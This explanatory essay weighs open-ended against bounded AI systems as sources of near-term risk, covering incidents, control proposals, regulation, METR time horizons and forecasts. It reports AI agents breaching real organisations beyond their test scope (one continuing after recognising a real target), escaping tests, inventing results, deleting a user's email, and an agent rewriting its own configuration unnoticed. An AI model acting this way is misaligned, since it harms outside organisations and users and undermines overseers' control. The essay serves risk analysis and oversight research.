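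To separate the causes, testers would need to give the same models the same challenges on a realistic but sealed network, varying whether the task was solvable, whether the prompt stated the scope, and whether there was a way out. If agents left their scope only when the task was impossible or the prompt was vague, the rival reading would be right. Anthropic acknowledges that the results from its three models can't replace such an experiment. The models faced different tasks, so its observation that the newest one behaved best rests on a single run.

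### What incident records leave out

Waymo is the only operator whose crash rate IIHS could calculate, because it is the only one that publishes its mileage. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

Agent activity has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to the mile. Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500 and AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12, but these rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the agents were. AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, used only two simulated networks, and had let its agents onto the internet. Some of its runs also affected later ones, because agents reused what earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, but if there were at least 20,000, at most 6% joined the message board.

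Counts of incidents are even harder to interpret. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or invented results. Nobody knows how many runs those 44 cases came from. Incidents also vary widely in size. OpenAI's one incident involved 700 agents, while Anthropic's six runs were counted as three incidents.

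Most of what outsiders know comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the end of July. The independent investigation also depended on OpenAI for its data, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they had this relationship in mind while drafting, because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

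Public databases inherit these gaps and can add their own errors. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor with an AI-written summary, says the breaches occurred because misconfigured tests caused the models to malfunction. Someone who counted causes from such entries would record Anthropic's preferred explanation as fact and miss that one model continued after recognising a real target.

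All three records also come from tests in which people had asked the models to attack something and switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked what its models did. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. That is somewhat reassuring, but people would have to look for such behaviour to find it. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, and the company discovered the breaches only in late July, when events at OpenAI led it to search its transcripts.

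## What the distinction means for near-term risk

AI systems can cause harm even when their outputs are limited. OpenAI's agents, which could only write text and call tools, attacked another company, and the Dutch benefits model, which could only output a score, helped push families deep into debt. Researchers draw different lessons from such cases. Some expect the harm of the next few years to come mainly from error, bias and misuse, because AI will remain a tool that people control. Others think open-ended systems bring dangers that ordinary safety checks will miss. A third group sets aside whether a system is open-ended and asks what it can access, how independently it acts and how skilled it is.

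### AI as a tool under human control

The best-known case for treating AI as a controllable tool is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Nor do they claim that AI is bounded in every sense or will stop improving. Their reasoning about runaway systems goes roughly like this:

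1. AI does most of its good and harm when organisations put it to use, not while developers are building it.
2. Organisations adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are costly.
3. Before anyone trusts a system with important decisions, it has to prove reliable on less important ones.
4. Therefore, dangerous behaviour will usually come to light while people can still correct it.

They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

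"AI as Normal Technology" calls the risk of catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Catastrophic misalignment is when an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results. The paper argues that if AI is normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality and mass surveillance are far more important risks.

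A bounded system can do harm by being wrong. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

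The incidents of summer 2026 count against the argument's first and third steps. The agents reached real organisations while developers were still testing them, so the harm happened during the stage that was supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour safely. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that the problem of securing increasingly capable agents remains unsolved. This brings them closer to people who worry about misalignment. Some safety researchers try to make systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, while others concentrate on external controls (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*), and an organisation can do both.

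The original essay also made the testable prediction that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a warning sign for the prediction but doesn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment.

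Their critics also object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, since an unprecedented technology could also start slowly. Narayanan's interviewer at Persuasion (2026) thought that something on the scale of electricity was fairly abnormal even if it took decades. The objection is fair, but slow adoption would still give institutions time to react, whatever the technology is called.

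Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. An earlier version, *The Myth of AGI*, traces predictions of AI-caused doom to three related fallacies. This is a useful warning against building laws around a milestone that nobody can define, but an agent doesn't have to be an AGI to break into a company. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, has suggested that something like AGI may already exist, yet in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he considers human extinction through AI about as likely as an alien landing. People's beliefs about AGI are therefore a poor guide to their beliefs about risk.

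### Safety checks on systems that keep changing

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems need safety methods of their own, because a check at one moment can't cover what such a system will produce later. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would do, and Mₜ what an observer knows at time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

and an artifact passes the check if this is at most some limit ε. A one-time check fails if an artifact passes but a later one would exceed the limit. In an open-ended system, there are always later artifacts that are harder to predict, so Sheth and colleagues conclude that approval today says little about next year's output.

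An AI system can be hard to predict without being harmful. AlphaGo's moves surprised professional Go players but couldn't hurt anyone. If a mathematics program runs on an isolated computer, its next theorem may be impossible to guess, but it will still be a text file on that computer as long as the isolation holds. Novelty therefore makes it unsafe to judge future outputs by samples of past ones, but it doesn't weaken a limit on what any output can do. Sampling can also fail for a system that isn't open-ended. A chatbot with fixed weights might give harmless answers for a month and then a dangerous one when somebody asks a new question.

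Two of their examples come from OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's accounts. One agent had been told to ask before acting, but it lost this instruction when it condensed its working memory. It then began deleting the user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. This memory failure has little to do with open-endedness. The other example supports their argument better. An agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and two weeks passed before anyone noticed that its behaviour had changed. Anyone who inspected the agent on the first day would have approved a configuration that soon changed.

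Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. This is plausible where people have to examine every output. If a system produces 500 designs a day and its reviewers can assess 50, they must slow it down or let 90% through unexamined. This trade-off is common but not inevitable, because a faster automatic checker could ease it without any loss of novelty, as Lean does for the correctness of proofs.

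Hughes and colleagues, who want to build open-ended AI, consider the danger greater when a system acts directly on its surroundings than when it gives its results to people. They also say that people must understand enough of what the system produces to supervise it. If its artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, the system may be unsafe, and under their definition it is no longer open-ended for human observers. A law covering only systems that are open-ended for human observers could therefore stop applying to a system just as people lost the ability to supervise it.

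### Reach, autonomy and skill

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed describing agents by their autonomy, their generality, the complexity of their goals and their power to affect their surroundings, but not by whether they are open-ended. The case for judging risk this way is that a system can do serious damage by itself only if it can reach something valuable, act without a person's approval and is skilled enough to succeed. An open-ended search for better ways to pack boxes may have access only to its own database, while an agent with a single fixed goal, a network connection and expert hacking skills meets all three conditions.

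The incidents of 2026 fit this account well. The Dutch model caused harm through the actions of officials, so assessors also have to consider what the institution using a system can do.

The approach is also limited because a skill rating describes a system at only one moment. A system that learns from its own work can pass an assessment in January and exceed the same limit by June, even if its permissions don't change. Sheth and colleagues have a good point here. Whether a system is open-ended is a poor guide to how dangerous it is today, but it affects how long today's rating will remain valid.

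### Where laws and companies draw the line

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The Act presumes that such a model could pose a "systemic" risk, meaning one with effects across the EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Novelty isn't part of either definition. Training computation is easy to count, but the count excludes the tools and computation a model has when in use, which can greatly affect what it achieves.

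The Act regulates narrow systems according to their use. It classes AI that helps decide who may receive public benefits as high-risk, however simple the program. An amendment moved the start of the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A high-risk system that keeps learning needs a new assessment after unforeseen changes that affect compliance, but not after changes the provider specified in advance. A provider can't list every future change to an open-ended system, so it would have to specify limits that apply to all of them.

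Technical standards have a similar problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. An assessment normally starts from the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. A benefits classifier has one intended use, but nobody can list every use of a model that writes programs. The paper also says that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

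The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It counts loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a malfunction. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems weren't yet capable of this. The summer's incidents don't overturn that judgement, because people regained control, but the incidents show that agents can do damage before they have that capability.

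AI companies set thresholds for specific dangerous skills. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic judged in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

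The self-improvement thresholds come closest to open-endedness, but they concern how much AI speeds up research, and faster research could still consist of familiar experiments. Another drawback of all these thresholds is that each company decides whether its own model has crossed the ones it wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a particular use of a skill is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and the difference may be visible only in the software that sends it. They therefore want the main defences against misuse, such as email filters and security training, to be outside the model.

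### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of progress in agents, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR collects tasks, records or estimates how long skilled people need for each, and has the model attempt them. It then fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, and the model may take much more or less time.

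A long horizon doesn't imply reliability. With a horizon of 10 hours and b = 0.8, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 1 hour 46 minutes, and a 99% chance only on those that take about 2 minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| **GPT-5** | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
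| **Claude Opus 4.5** | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | METR tested an early version in spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January data gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

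METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model often fails, and the best models often fail on too few of the current ones. The lack of a precise figure for the newest models therefore doesn't indicate that progress has slowed.

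METR's time horizon would not measure open-endedness even with an unlimited supply of longer tasks, because each task has a stated goal and a way to score the result, so somebody has already chosen the problem. A model could reach a horizon of 1,000 hours by doing long but familiar jobs. POET kept generating new obstacle courses for thousands of iterations, though its walkers couldn't do any of METR's tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related criticism of benchmarks in general, that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes the launch of CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks.

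The horizon is more useful for judging risk than this criticism suggests, because it indicates how much an agent might accomplish between human checks. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so an annual safety review could be badly out of date before the next one.

### Proposals to keep AI bounded

Some researchers would rather design AI so that it stays within limits. Their proposals restrict different things, and each gives something up.

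Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests providing advanced AI abilities through many separate services. One service might design a drug, another look for side effects and a third plan a trial, each with a definite task and limited time and computing. Companies could automate AI research this way without building a single agent that pursues its own goals across every field. Somebody would have to divide up the work and connect the results, however. General-purpose models have weakened the separation Drexler had in mind, because one model can now provide all three services, and its weaknesses would affect all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that companies will be constantly tempted to let AI handle larger jobs from end to end, but they think the resulting safety problems will hold companies back.

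Aguirre describes "Tool AI" in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He would not allow anyone to build a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high capability. He would allow an autonomous bidding program, a small general language model, or the extremely capable AlphaGo, because each has only one of the three. Systems that combine two would need careful management. An autonomous system would also need a guarantee about what it can do, which he defines as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe that number. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the program off.

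Such proofs are feasible today for short programs and simple properties. Extending them to a large neural network is much more ambitious, and a proof about a program on one computer wouldn't cover a copy on another. Aguirre also allows composite systems that are general and capable as a whole, although no component is. This makes the proposal more practical, but Sheth and colleagues warn that components that behave well individually can produce harmful results together.

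Aguirre accepts that some medical advances would come later without AGI, and considers this a real drawback. He also expects Tool AI to leave serious risks, including help with chemical weapons, impersonation, job losses and manipulation. He thinks these are probably manageable, at least while tools are about as powerful as the leading systems of 2025. The leading systems of late 2026 are much more powerful than that.

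*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wrote the paper with another group of colleagues. One part of the system would generate theories to account for data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system could also check other AI systems' proposed actions by estimating the probability that each would cause harm and blocking it if the estimate was too high.

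Such a guard would need a very strict limit. Suppose it allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and 1,000 agents each take 10,000 actions a day. If every action came close to the limit, there would be about 10 serious accidents a day. The guard's estimates would also have to be accurate for actions unlike any in its training data, which is where the weather models did worst.

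A further objection is that other software could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. If a program repeatedly queries the model for the action that would best achieve some goal, then carries out the answer, the combined system pursues the goal even if the model doesn't. Keeping the system bounded would therefore depend on its internal design and on controlling who can connect it to which other systems.

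### How far forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

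The two groups' medians are close, but forecasters may still disagree, since a median only marks the middle of a range of opinions. Forecasts also depend on the definition used. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters in 2025 considered 95% likely by 2040. That question required only exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science, so someone could accept both forecasts without contradiction.

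The panel may also be too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Good benchmark scores don't show that AI can do every job, but they are a reason not to assume we have until 2050.

The institute's definition covers research scientists, so an AI that met it would have to be good at choosing problems as well as solving them. The forecast is therefore partly about open-endedness. But it offers little guidance on near-term risk, because agents that fall far short of the definition have already broken into real systems.

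### Three systems compared

Three example systems make it easier to judge how useful the distinction is in practice: a benefits classifier whose scores officials use to demand repayments, a coding agent with access to a user's files and the internet, and a program search that rewrites its own code on a server that can download software. The ratings below are rough judgements, and a higher rating means more risk.

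| | Benefits classifier | Coding agent | Self-modifying program search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach of its actions** | High: officials may act on any score | High: files, accounts and websites | Medium: its server and whatever it can contact |
| **Unforeseen means** | Low: it can only output a score | High: it can write and run new programs | High: it can also rewrite its tools and monitoring |
| **Speed** | Medium: instant scores, but slow official decisions | High: many steps before anyone reads the log | Medium: it has to test each new version |
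| **Difficulty of reversal** | High: a refund doesn't undo years of debt | Medium: backups restore files but can't recall leaked data | Low on its own server, where it archives old versions; high outside |
| **Ability to gain skills** | Low: none until staff retrain it | Medium: it can save notes and tools | High: it exists to improve itself |

Now suppose the developer of each system says that it is "bounded". Whether any rating should change depends on which limit the developer means:

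| Limit | Ratings that change |
|---|---|
| **A fixed action set** | None, because all three systems already have one |
| **A fixed objective** | None, because a system can pursue a fixed objective by unforeseen means |
| **No network, and a person approves every action with outside effects** | Reach falls for the agent and the search; the agent also becomes slower and its mistakes easier to reverse |
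| **Constant weights and code, and no saved notes or tools** | Ability to gain skills falls to low for the agent and the search, which then stops modifying itself |

None of these limits lowers the classifier's ratings, because the classifier already operates within all of them. Giving families an explanation and a quick appeal before anyone demands money would help more. The limits also don't stop the coding agent from finding unforeseen methods, though restricting its permissions reduces the damage those methods can do.

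The ability to gain skills is the row most closely tied to open-endedness, and it determines how often the other ratings need checking. An assessor could re-rate the classifier whenever staff retrain it or officials change how they use it. The coding agent could be re-rated whenever it gets a new model, new tools or wider permissions. The program search changes itself, so its operator would have to keep testing it while it runs and stop it if a new version exceeded the agreed limits.
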